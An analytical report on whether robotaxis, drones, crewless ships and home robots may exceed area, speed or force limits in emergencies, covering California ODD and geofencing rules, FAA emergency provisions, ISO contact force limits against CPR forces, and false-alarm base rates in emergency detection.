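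Some boundaries mark the edge of the area a developer has mapped and tested. The streets around the hospital may be ordinary, and the only difference may be that people know less about how the car behaves there. Other boundaries keep the machine away from something, such as bathers, airliners or a street full of fire hoses, so the danger begins as soon as it crosses. A boundary can also exist only because of licensing, for instance if a company has a permit for one county and has not yet applied for the next. A car that went 400 metres into the next county would break a rule but might not endanger anyone.

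### A hospital outside the service area

California is stricter about area than about speed. A manufacturer must apply to the California DMV again before it raises its cars' maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the figure on its permit, or before it adds any new geographic area, however small. It must also update its safety case, the structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, and for an ordinary car it must complete at least 25,000 autonomous test miles across the intended operational design domain (ODD).

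This seems the wrong way round for the woman in the robotaxi. Suppose the hospital is 400 metres past the boundary, and stopping at the boundary to wait for an ambulance would delay her by five minutes. If we use the lower survival figure and the 14% share of time-critical cases from the six-kilometre example, crossing the boundary saves about 49 lives per million such trips. Ordinary driving kills about 0.004 people per million trips of 400 metres. The car would therefore have to be about 12,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary driver on those streets before crossing killed more people than it saved.

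Even a badly confused car is unlikely to be that dangerous at low speed. It is much more likely to get stuck. A car that has never seen the hospital's barrier or its one-way ambulance ramp might stop in front of them with the patient inside and an ambulance behind. If getting stuck costs her ten minutes compared with waiting at the boundary, and *q* is the chance that it happens, crossing gains time on average only if

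5 × (1 − *q*) > 10 × *q*

which means that *q* must be below one in three. A competent car would probably manage that, but nobody has tested this one there.

There is still a good argument for the strict rule. A car that can't drive itself outside its ODD will stay inside it whatever goes wrong, including a corrupted map, a hacker or a passenger who lies about chest pain. A car that can leave for a good reason could also leave because of any of these.

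California requires manufacturers to describe how a car would react if it found itself outside its domain, a rule that seems to be about cars that stray or meet unexpected conditions. One acceptable reaction is to keep going until the car reaches a safe place to stop, and a hospital forecourt is one. But a manufacturer could hardly plan trips across the boundary while certifying that its cars can't make them.

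Hospital locations are fixed, so the company could avoid most of this trouble in advance. It could test the streets leading to every emergency department near its boundary and ask the DMV to add them to the permit, perhaps for medical trips only. The required 25,000 miles would be a small burden for Waymo, whose cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

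California already has an exception to an area limit, though it is for heavy driverless trucks, which must normally keep to specified routes. If conditions on the route call for a detour, a remote assistant or remote driver follows the directions of first responders or traffic controllers. The truck may take an alternate route only if it needs to keep moving for safety, not for commercial reasons. If the detour conflicts with size or weight limits, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while somebody checks whether it can use the road. The rule wasn't written for sick passengers, but it shows that a regulator can make an area limit conditional without leaving the decision to the vehicle.

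A police officer could also drive the car across, since the ODD restricts only the automated system. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, an officer needed about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Most ambulances take longer than that to arrive, but this option only helps a passenger who already has an officer with her.

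### When responders close an area

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to order driverless cars out of an area. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a dispatcher, police officer or other first responder can send the company an emergency geofencing message. The message identifies a place by address, intersection or coordinates and gives an initial duration, which the official can extend.

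The company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the statute sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. In its April 2026 announcement, California DMV described the power more strongly, saying that cars inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and a violation may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. But the regulation follows the statute. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it rewrote its definition of an "avoidance area" after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law.

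Legislators passed the statute after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. A case in Dallas shows why responders want such a power. DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that, after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews.

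Suppose responders close an area that includes the hospital the robotaxi is heading for. The statute makes no exception for a car with a sick passenger, and it probably doesn't need one. The company's remote staff must be able to move a car as an official directs, so the people who closed the area can let this car through. They know whether the street is full of gas, which the car may be unable to detect. A machine has very little reason to cross such a boundary on its own judgement when somebody at the scene can decide whether to let it through.

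A machine can also rescue someone while obeying the order. For example, a robotaxi leaving the zone can take an injured bystander with it, though waiting for that person to climb in may delay its exit.

### Whose emergency counts for a drone

American drone law contains something close to a rescue exception. Under *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* (eCFR), part of the federal rules for small drones, a remote pilot facing an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from "any rule of this part" to the extent necessary to respond. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

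It is unclear whether a drowning swimmer counts as an in-flight emergency. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the drone is in flight and the rule doesn't specify whose emergency it must be.

The history of the rule makes the argument weak. The FAA first proposed to give drone pilots no emergency power, because a small drone is manoeuvrable and a pilot in trouble could easily land it (the FAA's discussion is reprinted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.21 In-flight emergency*). That reasoning makes sense only if the emergency is the drone's own, because landing the drone does nothing for a swimmer. The FAA later decided to grant the power, but nothing in the wording of the rule suggests that it had also begun to think about people in the water.

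Even a generous reading of the rules wouldn't allow the pilot to fly the drone past the waterline, because the pilot may deviate only from the FAA's small-drone rules, and the town set the boundary at the lake. The FAA might well decide not to punish a pilot who saved somebody's life, but a company can't rely on that when designing a fleet.

eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* gives pilots of crewed aircraft almost the same power, in nearly the same words. Their emergencies can involve the people on board, and pilots routinely divert for a passenger with a heart attack. If road law had a similar rule, the woman in the robotaxi would have a much better claim under it than the swimmer, because her emergency is inside the vehicle.

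For emergencies on the ground, the FAA prefers to give permission before the flight. Its Special Governmental Interest process offers fast approvals to organisations that are fighting a fire, searching for a missing person or responding to a disaster. Applicants must already have a certified remote pilot or an FAA authorisation. This process suits a search that lasts all night, but it is too slow to help a swimmer who will be underwater within a minute.

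### Flying out of sight

A drone that diverts to an emergency will often fly out of its pilot's sight, and most commercial drones in the United States need an individual waiver to do that. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that this rule seriously restricts drones in disasters, when the area needing help may stretch for dozens of miles.

The FAA proposed a general framework for such flights, called Part 108, in August 2025. The deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026, and *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under federal review on 3 December. The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, except around airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the comment period in January to get more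 input on these right-of-way rules, and the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

Those gaps matter more for rescue than for parcel delivery because emergencies attract aircraft. A drone that leaves its route to help at an accident is flying towards the same place as the rescue helicopter, which may be flying low and far from any heliport. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) mentions that an unauthorised drone hit a firefighting aircraft in January 2025, and a drone flying to help can do the same damage.

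### DJI gives the decision back to the pilot

DJI, a Chinese company, made the drone in that collision and was changing its own area limits at about the same time. Its drones had carried a voluntary geofencing system since 2013. In the United States, the system stopped users from flying over places such as airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas*. On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its American no-fly zones into warning zones, where the app still alerts the pilot but no longer blocks the flight (DJI, 2025). DJI had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

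One of DJI's reasons directly concerns rescue. A pilot could get instant official approval to fly near an airport and still have to apply to DJI, wait for a manual review and install an unlocking licence. DJI calls such delays "simply unacceptable" for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. The company also wanted to leave responsibility with the operator and had other reasons to simplify its system, so rescue may have mattered less to its decision than it suggests. But the problem is real, because the drone went on enforcing a limit that the aviation authority had already lifted.

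Removing the lock for everybody was a crude fix. DJI could instead have connected the lock to official approvals, so that the drone unlocked whenever the FAA gave permission. That would have served a fire department equally well and still blocked hobbyists near a wildfire. It wouldn't have helped a pilot with no time to ask for permission, who can now fly past the warning and account for the flight afterward.

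### Defibrillators by drone in Sweden

Swedish researchers have tried the opposite approach, making rescue flights the drone's normal use. Sofia Schierbeck and colleagues described the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023. They stationed drones with defibrillators in western Sweden and connected them to the emergency dispatch system. Before the first alert, the operator had arranged the flying areas and permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight.

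Between April 2021 and May 2022, a drone took off in response to 72 of 211 alerts for suspected cardiac arrest and delivered a defibrillator in 58 cases. The researchers had arrival times for both the drone and the ambulance in 55 cases. The drone arrived first in 37 of these, with a median lead of 3 minutes 14 seconds. Of those 37 patients, 18 were in cardiac arrest. Bystanders attached the defibrillator to six of them and shocked two, one of whom was alive 30 days later.

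One survivor is weak evidence that the drones save lives, especially without a control group. Permission to cross the airspace was only a small part of what it took to get a defibrillator onto a patient. The drones stayed on the ground for two thirds of the alerts, and 12 of the 18 patients in cardiac arrest who could have benefited from an early defibrillator never had it attached.

In 19 of the 37 cases where the drone arrived first, the patient was not in cardiac arrest. These false alarms did little harm because no drone had to break a limit. They mostly meant a wasted flight through airspace that the operator had already arranged to use. A speeding robotaxi with the same false alarm rate would needlessly endanger pedestrians on about half its trips.

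### Ships must go

At sea, the law requires help rather than merely permitting it. Under regulation 33 of chapter V of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, a ship's master who learns that people are in distress must go to their assistance with all speed if the ship is in a position to help. Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) obliges states to impose a similar duty on the masters of ships that fly their flag. But UNCLOS doesn't require a master to put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger, and SOLAS lets a master stay away if going would be unreasonable or unnecessary.

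A ship's master who doesn't go to help must write the reason in the logbook. Under the drone rule, a pilot may have to explain why he broke a rule, but he doesn't have to report a decision to keep to the rules, even if somebody drowns as a result.

The difference makes sense because there are no ambulances in mid-ocean. The nearest cargo ship may be the only help for hours, and every crew might need the same help one day, so each has good reason to accept the duty in advance. But if an ambulance is five minutes away on a city street, requiring every passing robotaxi to divert would add little help and would increase traffic.

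Ships without crews make this old duty harder to fulfil. The IMO (2026), the UN's shipping agency, announced on 21 May that it had adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, is voluntary for at least two years, and applies to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage in international trade, according to CNSS's *IMO Adopts World's First Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Ships* (2026). Work on making it binding under SOLAS will begin only after governments have tried it out, as Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports.

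The IMO's code for autonomous ships covers search and rescue. While drafting it in June 2025, the IMO's safety committee decided that unmanned ships should be able to assist people in distress, according to Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). The code also keeps a human master, who has overall responsibility even when not on board, as PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* explains. This means there is still someone to carry out the SOLAS duty to assist, which falls on the master.

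If a duty to assist binds only ships that are able to help, owners can avoid it by building ships that can't. A crewless ship with no ladder, no raft to drop and no loudspeaker could sail past a sinking yacht, and its master, in an office ashore, could truthfully log that it had no means of assisting. Requiring the equipment will close that gap if the code becomes binding.

How much a crewless ship can help is less clear. It can relay the distress call, keep its cameras on the people in the water, shelter them from the wind and perhaps release a raft, but it can't easily lift an unconscious person over the side of a tall hull. It also has no crew to endanger, which removes one of the usual excuses for staying away. The master can therefore take more risks with the ship, just as a company can with an empty robotaxi.

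### Which arrangement fits which boundary

A ship's duty to divert would be hard to apply to robotaxis. An ocean-going ship that changes course usually sails through water much like that on its planned route, whereas a robotaxi that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) enters streets where nobody has tested it. A legislature would have to get routes to hospitals approved before it could reasonably require robotaxis to take patients there.

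Emergency discretion, which the drone rule allows, depends on a capable person to exercise it. Aviation authorities trust pilots with it because pilots are trained and can lose their licences. Such discretion works poorly where the boundary marks the limit of a machine's competence, because the machine's judgement beyond it may be just as untested as its driving. It makes more sense where the machine works equally well on both sides of the boundary and a person can see whether the reason for the boundary still holds.

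The lake is such a place. The drone flies as well over water as over sand, and the town drew the line to protect bathers. If the beach is empty at dusk, there are no bathers to protect, and if it is crowded, the drone can fly out beside the bathing area instead of over it. The lifeguard on duty can see the conditions, so the town could authorise them to open the water to a drone by pressing a button. The town and the drone company would have to agree on this before the season starts, along with the route, the height and a way to attach the float. In an emergency, the lifeguard would then need a few seconds to decide whether to let the drone cross the waterline.

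## How much force may a robot use on a person it is helping?

The home robot is already beside the man on the kitchen floor, but its maker has capped how hard its arms may press. If his heart has stopped, he needs chest compressions, which often break ribs. The usual contact limits, however, are meant to prevent any injury when a robot bumps into a worker.

### How a contact limit works

A robot can hurt someone by squeezing or hitting them, and the force limits differ. In quasi-static contact, the body part is clamped, for instance between a robot arm and a table, and the force lasts. In transient contact, the body part can move away, so the force is brief. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*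 that the specification treats contacts shorter than half a second as transient and allows at least twice as much force in them, because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

The specification limits both force and pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact. The corner of a tool can exceed the pressure limit with very little force. A large padded arm might stay far below the pressure limit and still damage deeper tissue or knock someone over. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, a robot system fails if it exceeds either limit. These are some of its force limits, in newtons (N):

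| Body region | Clamped | Free to move away |
|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | no higher value |
| Face | 65 | no higher value |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 |

The force limit for clamping a person's chest is roughly the weight of 14 kg. For the head, DGUV says the workplace should be laid out to prevent contact. That makes sense in a factory, but a rescuer may have to tilt an unconscious person's head to open the airway. A robot could do this gently enough to meet the force limit and still break the rule against touching the head.

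The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers until it began to hurt. DGUV set each limit at the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers seem to have already felt some pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. A later report published by DGUV calls the existing limits preliminary and says nobody had verified them in experiments on people. That criticism presumably applies to the force limits, since the pressure limits came from tests on volunteers. The report proposes replacements based on impact and pinching tests with more than 100 people.

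According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO nevertheless moved the old values unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the part of its industrial robot standard that covers installed robots. The 140 N chest limit is therefore a cautious estimate for healthy adults, not the force at which a chest breaks. It may be less cautious for a frail 85-year-old than for the workers it was meant to protect.

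By the time a robot feels a collision, it may be too late to reduce the force, so engineers convert the limit into a maximum speed. They model the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for soft tissue. The spring must be able to absorb the energy of the impact without exceeding the permitted force, which gives

*v* = (*F* ÷ √*k*) × √(1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

where *v* is the highest permitted speed, *F* the force limit, *k* the stiffness of the tissue, *m*ᵣ the moving mass of the robot and *m*ₕ the mass of the body part.

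A robot has to move its arms more slowly around someone who has collapsed than around someone standing. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and a mass of 40 kg for the chest. If the robot's arm has an effective mass of 10 kg, it may hit a standing person's chest at up to 0.63 metres per second. A man lying on his back can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues would treat his mass as infinite. With the 140 N limit for clamped contact, the permitted speed falls to 0.28 metres per second.

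### Which standard covers a home robot

The maker of a laundry robot doesn't have to follow the industrial values. Part 1 of the industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself and assumes a workplace closed to the public, with working adults as operators. Part 2 excludes healthcare robots, household robots, service robots that the public can reach, and any lifting or transporting of people. Even in a factory, Annex M is "informative", meaning it gives guidance rather than requirements. A maker of home robots may still use its values, because a court or a safety inspector would probably recognise them.

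The closest standard for the robot in the kitchen is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, machines that carry people and devices that support a wearer's body. A revision widens its scope to service robots in general. The standard excludes medical devices and relies heavily on the maker's own assessment of the risks in the robot's intended uses. If the maker intended the robot only to fold laundry and load dishwashers, that assessment will contain little about resuscitation.

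A robot on legs could also fall on the person it is helping. To press hard on the person's chest, it would have to lean over and put much of its weight on them, and it could lose its balance. ISO has been working on a standard for robots that must actively keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, but it is for industrial machines. A two-legged home robot could therefore need principles from one standard on balance, another on service robots and possibly a third on medical equipment.

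The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the directive on which DGUV based its guidance. It covers household machines as well as industrial ones. It contains general safety requirements but no table of permitted forces. Makers usually meet these requirements by following recognised standards.

Two of these requirements apply directly to a rescue exception. The maker must establish the limits of the machine's safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must also stay within its defined task and movement space. A robot that decided for itself to exceed its force cap would probably violate both. But a maker could define resuscitation as a task in advance and give it separate limits.

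The industrial standard supports the same conclusion. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the 2025 edition because only an application can be shown to be safe for work alongside people, and an application includes the task program as well as the arm. By that reasoning, folding towels and compressing a chest would be separate applications that each need their own evidence of safety, even if the same arm did both.

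### Pressing on a chest

For an average adult, the American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025) recommends chest compressions 5 to 6 cm deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute. Estimates of the force this takes agree fairly well. *Chest compression efficacy of child resuscitators* cites a 2010 study that put it at about 500 N for 5.1 cm. *Finite Element Analysis of a Rib Cage Model*, a computer simulation, gives about 500 N for 5 cm and 550 N for 6 cm.

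The best figures for chest compression force come from patients. *Injuries associated with mechanical chest compressions and active decompressions* (Petrovich, Berve and colleagues, 2023) reports data from machines that Oslo ambulance crews used on people in cardiac arrest. The median force was 460 N, at a median depth of 5.1 cm, and half of the patients needed between 400 and 530 N.

That is 3.3 times the clamped limit for the chest and 1.6 times the transient limit. It isn't obvious which limit would apply. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how engineers interpret the specification, shows that the specification defines the types of contact in two ways. One definition depends only on whether the body part can move away, while the other also depends on how long the force lasts. The man's chest is clamped because his back is against the floor, but each compression lasts only about a quarter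 of a second. Even the higher limit is too low for resuscitation, so the ambiguity makes no difference in this case.

A robot that kept to the limits would hardly help him. The patients' chests sank about 1 mm for every 9 N of force. At that rate, 140 N would push the chest down by about 1.6 cm and 280 N by about 3.1 cm, though these figures are rough because a chest doesn't behave like an ideal spring. The studies behind the American guideline found better survival with compressions of at least 5 cm than with those under 4 cm. Weak compressions could even do harm if a neighbour assumed they were adequate and didn't take over.

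A robot could give chest compressions without exceeding the pressure limit. Pressing with 460 N through a pad of 40 square centimetres would produce about 12 N per square centimetre, a tenth of the limit at the breastbone. The robot would exceed only the force limit, which protects the tissue deep inside the chest that a rescuer is trying to squeeze.

The robot would still need a limit during resuscitation, because some studies have linked compressions deeper than 6 cm to lower survival. A higher force cap alone would not be enough, because chests differ in stiffness. In the simulation, only 50 N separated a compression of 5 cm from one of 6 cm, but the middle half of the Oslo patients differed by up to 130 N. A robot that always pressed with 500 N would go too deep on a soft chest and not deep enough on a stiff one. A second limit for resuscitation should therefore mainly limit depth, with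 a maximum force as a backup in case the robot measures the depth wrongly.

Changing the limit in software may also achieve nothing, because the robot needs enough weight to press down with. The study of child resuscitators found that children under 40 kg were increasingly unable to do standard compressions. A 30 kg robot that leaned on the man's chest without bracing itself would start to lift off the floor at about 300 N. A maker that wanted its robot to do compressions would have to design it for them from the start.

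### Machines that already do compressions

Ambulance crews have used mechanical chest-compression devices for years. The LUCAS 2, the device used in the Oslo study, is a piston with a suction cup that compresses the chest about 5.3 cm, 102 times a minute. A plate under the patient's back takes the opposing force, so the machine doesn't have to be heavy.

The limits for industrial robots never applied to the LUCAS because it is a medical device, which European law defines by the medical purpose its maker gives it. The maker has to show that the device is safe and works for that purpose, and that its benefits outweigh the injuries it causes. Pain thresholds hardly matter for a patient whose heart has stopped. In return for permission for the device to press this hard, the maker accepts a narrow purpose, a fixed depth and rate, and use only by trained users.

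Even with all this, the devices have not clearly saved more lives than people have. Drennan, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *2025 International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation Consensus on Science With Treatment Recommendations*, reviewed 11 randomised trials that compared mechanical compressions with manual ones. Three of them were large trials outside hospital:

- CIRC tested the AutoPulse, which squeezes the chest with a band, in 4,231 patients. According to *Application of mechanical cardiopulmonary resuscitation devices and their value*, fewer patients in the AutoPulse group reached hospital or survived for 24 hours, but as many left hospital alive.
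- LINC tested the LUCAS in about 2,500 patients and found no significant difference in survival or brain function.
- PARAMEDIC tested the LUCAS in 4,471 patients and found no difference in survival. After statistical adjustment, the odds of surviving three months with good brain function were 28% lower with the device, but the unadjusted difference was not significant.

Among smaller trials, one with 767 patients found worse survival with a band device, while two with 133 and 150 patients found better survival with mechanical compressions. Drennan and colleagues advise against using the devices routinely, but accept their use where good manual compressions are impractical or would endanger the rescuer, for example in a moving ambulance.

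The trials compared the devices with trained crews, but the man in the kitchen has nobody, so compressions from a competent machine would very probably be better for him than none. The results are still discouraging for a home robot, because purpose-built devices that never tire, set up by professionals, did no better than human hands. Drennan and colleagues stress that crews need training to position the device quickly and correctly, because a badly placed one can injure internal organs. A home robot would have to find the right spot by itself, perhaps after turning the man over.

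The injuries are serious too. Petrovich and colleagues examined autopsy reports for 114 patients who died after treatment with one of two versions of the LUCAS. About 70% had broken ribs (typically five to seven), 46% had a broken breastbone and 9% had damage to internal organs. Survivors may well have fewer injuries, as these patients had typically received 36 minutes of compressions. Some of the damage may also have come from manual compressions, which crews usually gave for about ten minutes before using the machine. Earlier reviews that pooled several studies found more injuries with machines than with manual compressions, but the few randomised trials that reported injuries found no difference.

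No table of force limits based on pain or minor injury could permit chest compressions. The limits for resuscitation have to be based on evidence about which compressions keep people alive, and regulators would have to accept that most patients might be injured. That risk is easier to accept for a patient who would otherwise die than for someone who has fainted. The American Heart Association does find that manual compressions on unconscious people whose hearts were beating have not been associated with serious harm. But a human rescuer usually stops when the person groans or pushes him away, and a robot would have to do the same.

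A maker might avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the robot's force cap and supplying a separate, approved compression device. The robot would slide the back plate under the man, position the piston and switch on the device, which would do the dangerous pressing. The robot would still have to lift his shoulders, and because the device was designed for a trained user, somebody would have to show that the robot could replace one. Even so, this looks more practical than getting a whole laundry robot approved as a resuscitation machine.

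### Dragging someone out of a fire

Suppose instead that the kitchen is on fire and the man has passed out from the smoke. The robot has to pull him a few metres into the hall. If he weighs 80 kg and the floor is smooth, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, this takes about 314 N. If the robot holds both wrists, it pulls on each with about 157 N, just under the clamped limit of 160 N for the lower arm. On carpet, with a coefficient of 0.6, it would need about 235 N on each wrist, which exceeds the limit.

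But the table limits how hard a robot may press on a forearm and doesn't cover how hard it may pull on a shoulder joint. If the maker only raised the permitted force, the robot would be allowed to drag the man but would have no indication of when dragging him became dangerous. A second set of limits could cap the pull on each arm and the speed, and require the robot to keep his head from hitting the door frame.

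A limit matters most when something goes wrong. If the man's foot is caught under a cupboard, a robot with its limits suspended might keep pulling harder until something gives way. A human rescuer would feel the resistance and look for the cause. A robot with a maximum pull set a little above what friction normally requires would stop when the man didn't move, and could then check his feet.

A dislocated shoulder is almost certainly better than burning to death, so the permitted force could be fairly high, though the robot often wouldn't need that much. It could spread the load and spare the man's wrists by putting a strap around his chest or rolling him onto a blanket. The heat limit could be harder to justify exceeding, because a robot that failed in the doorway would block the way out for everyone else.

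Grabbing someone to save him is different from bumping into him by accident. Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* distinguishes desired contact from collisions, but says the load on the person should stay tolerable in both. Standards could set different limits for different kinds of contact. A catalogue summary of ISO 21260, a draft standard for machinery in general, describes separate groups for frequent, occasional and rare contact. Being dragged from a fire would fit the rare group reasonably well, but chest compressions would not, because the draft excludes medical devices.

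### When the robot itself has trapped someone

A robot can also cause the emergency. If an industrial arm pins a worker's hand against a bench, an emergency stop, which is usually safe, may make things worse because the brakes lock and the arm keeps crushing the hand.

Standards have for years covered how to free a person trapped by a robot. DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes so that someone can push the arm away. Both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on moving a robot without drive power and call for information about this in the instruction handbook.

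This leaves the force limit in place, because the motors stay off and a person supplies the force and chooses the direction. It suspends only the rule that a stopped robot must not move until somebody resets it, and only through a separate control that designers can test beforehand. Software doesn't have to judge whether the emergency is real, because the trapped worker or a colleague decides that. A false alarm usually does little harm, but a heavy arm can drop when its brakes release, so designers have to make sure it won't fall on the person it was holding.

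The arrangement works less well at home. A worker can learn where the release switch is and usually has colleagues nearby, but a child or a confused elderly man may be alone and unable to learn where the switch is. If a humanoid falls on someone, releasing its joints could leave the person under a limp 60 kg machine. To free the person, the robot would probably have to keep its motors on and roll away slowly, within a force limit the maker had set for that movement. If it couldn't, it would have to be light enough for the person to push off.

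## Can a machine tell a real emergency from a false one?

In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, Texas, the city's emergency services recorded 99 calls about robotaxi passengers who wouldn't respond. Local police and firefighters call these passengers "sleepers" because so many have fallen asleep. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital, according to Roger Patterson, a county ambulance commander quoted in Transport Topics.

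Waymo's remote staff usually try the speakers and cabin cameras before they call 911, but they can't shake a passenger by the shoulder as a taxi driver would. If the staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Patterson told the city council in April 2026 that the calls were "very resource-heavy" and that most of the passengers needed no further treatment.

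Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles and woke when firefighters opened the door. His six-minute trip had ended nearly an hour earlier, and a remote assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him. Kasendar didn't mind, and said the episode made him more likely to use Waymo. The procedure had sent firefighters to a healthy man, but if he had been having a stroke, the wait could have seriously harmed him.

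Robotaxi companies don't publish statistics on sleeping passengers or medical emergencies. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 similar incidents in 2025, but San Francisco released no numbers. The 3% excludes anyone a crew treated on the spot, and nobody has reported how many sick passengers the staff mistook for healthy ones. Still, about 97% of calls didn't lead to a hospital trip, even though a person had usually tried to check on the passenger first.

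### Why most alarms would be false

Real emergencies are rare, so a detector that monitors a huge number of healthy people will raise many false alarms even if it is seldom wrong about any one of them. Because of this base-rate problem, a high share of false alarms doesn't mean that the staff are careless.

Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose that one trip in 10,000 involves a true emergency, and that a detector in the cabin catches 95% of emergencies but also goes off on 1% of ordinary trips. In a million trips there are 100 emergencies, of which it catches 95. It also goes off on 9,999 of the other 999,900 trips. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. In general, the chance that an alarm is real is

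*b* × *h* ÷ (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of trips with an emergency, *h* the share of emergencies that the detector catches, and *f* the share of ordinary trips that set it off.

Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in a filing with California's utilities regulator. At half a million trips a week, the detector in the example would catch about 48 emergencies and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Catching every emergency would add only two or three a week. To make even half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly the rate of emergencies.

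Whether 1 in 106 is good enough depends on what the machine does next. If it asks the passenger whether she is all right, 5,000 people a week hear a slightly annoying question. If it calls 911 every time, the cities it serves get about 700 needless calls a day. If it speeds, 1 in 106 is barely better than 1 in 120, the break-even rate for speeding on the six-kilometre trip under the more cautious assumptions, and it is better only if minutes matter in every real emergency.

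### What a second check adds

A second check can help greatly if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The table continues the hypothetical example and assumes the machine acts only if both checks agree.

| Second check | Real emergencies flagged per week | False alarms per week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 5,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Independent and as accurate as the detector | 45 | 50 | about 1 in 2 |
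| Independent but weaker (catches 90%, wrongly confirms 10%) | 43 | 500 | 1 in 13 |
| Catches 95% but wrongly confirms half of the false alarms | 45 | 2,500 | 1 in 56 |

A second, equally good check also makes the machine miss more emergencies, about five of the 50 each week instead of two or three. That seems acceptable if a missed emergency only means the car keeps to the speed limit and calls for help as usual.

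It is hard to find checks that fail independently. A passenger who is fast asleep won't answer a question from the speaker or move on the cabin camera, and neither will one who is unconscious, so both checks can mistake sleep for an emergency. A breathing sensor would add new information, but it could still miss a stroke or an overdose, because people often keep breathing after either.

A second check is also no longer independent if it receives the first one's conclusion. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) describes a test of GPT-4V Turbo, an early vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. The test used 348 medical cases that the model had answered correctly from the images alone. Adding a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague cut its accuracy from 100% to 27%. A made-up patient history that pointed to the wrong disease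 cut it to 6.8%. Newer models may resist such suggestions better, but designers can avoid the risk by withholding the first check's conclusion from the second.

### Pictures that only look like emergencies

Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, tested 17 vision-language models on 100 pairs of generated images. Each pair shows an emergency and a similar-looking harmless scene, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a class practising on a mannequin. The models recognised between 70% and 100% of the emergencies, but they also called between 31% and 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. All 17 got the same seven safe scenes wrong, including a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen and ketchup that looked like blood.

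Usually the models identified the objects correctly but exaggerated the danger. One warned that a child's shirt could be a choking hazard. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Qwen model that judged whether an object might strike a construction worker. The model missed 55 hazards but raised 263 false alarms over distant objects. In 154 of those, its internal signals encoded the distance correctly.

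Bigger models weren't consistently better at avoiding false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4o called 54 of the 100 safe scenes dangerous, judging from the scores in Choi and colleagues' table, although they report 38% in the text. A mid-sized open model, InternVL3 8B, made the fewest errors on the safe scenes, with 31, but it missed 20 of the 100 emergencies. When the researchers told four models to answer "dangerous" only if the risk was clear and immediate, the models raised fewer false alarms and missed more emergencies.

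False-alarm rates this high are more relevant to a second check, because a first detector would mostly forward cases that look like emergencies. They wouldn't apply to ordinary taxi trips, since few passengers look as if they are dying. If GPT-4o did the second check for the hypothetical fleet and performed as it did on these images, about 2,700 false alarms a week would remain. The share of alarms that were real would rise only from 1 in 106 to 1 in 59.

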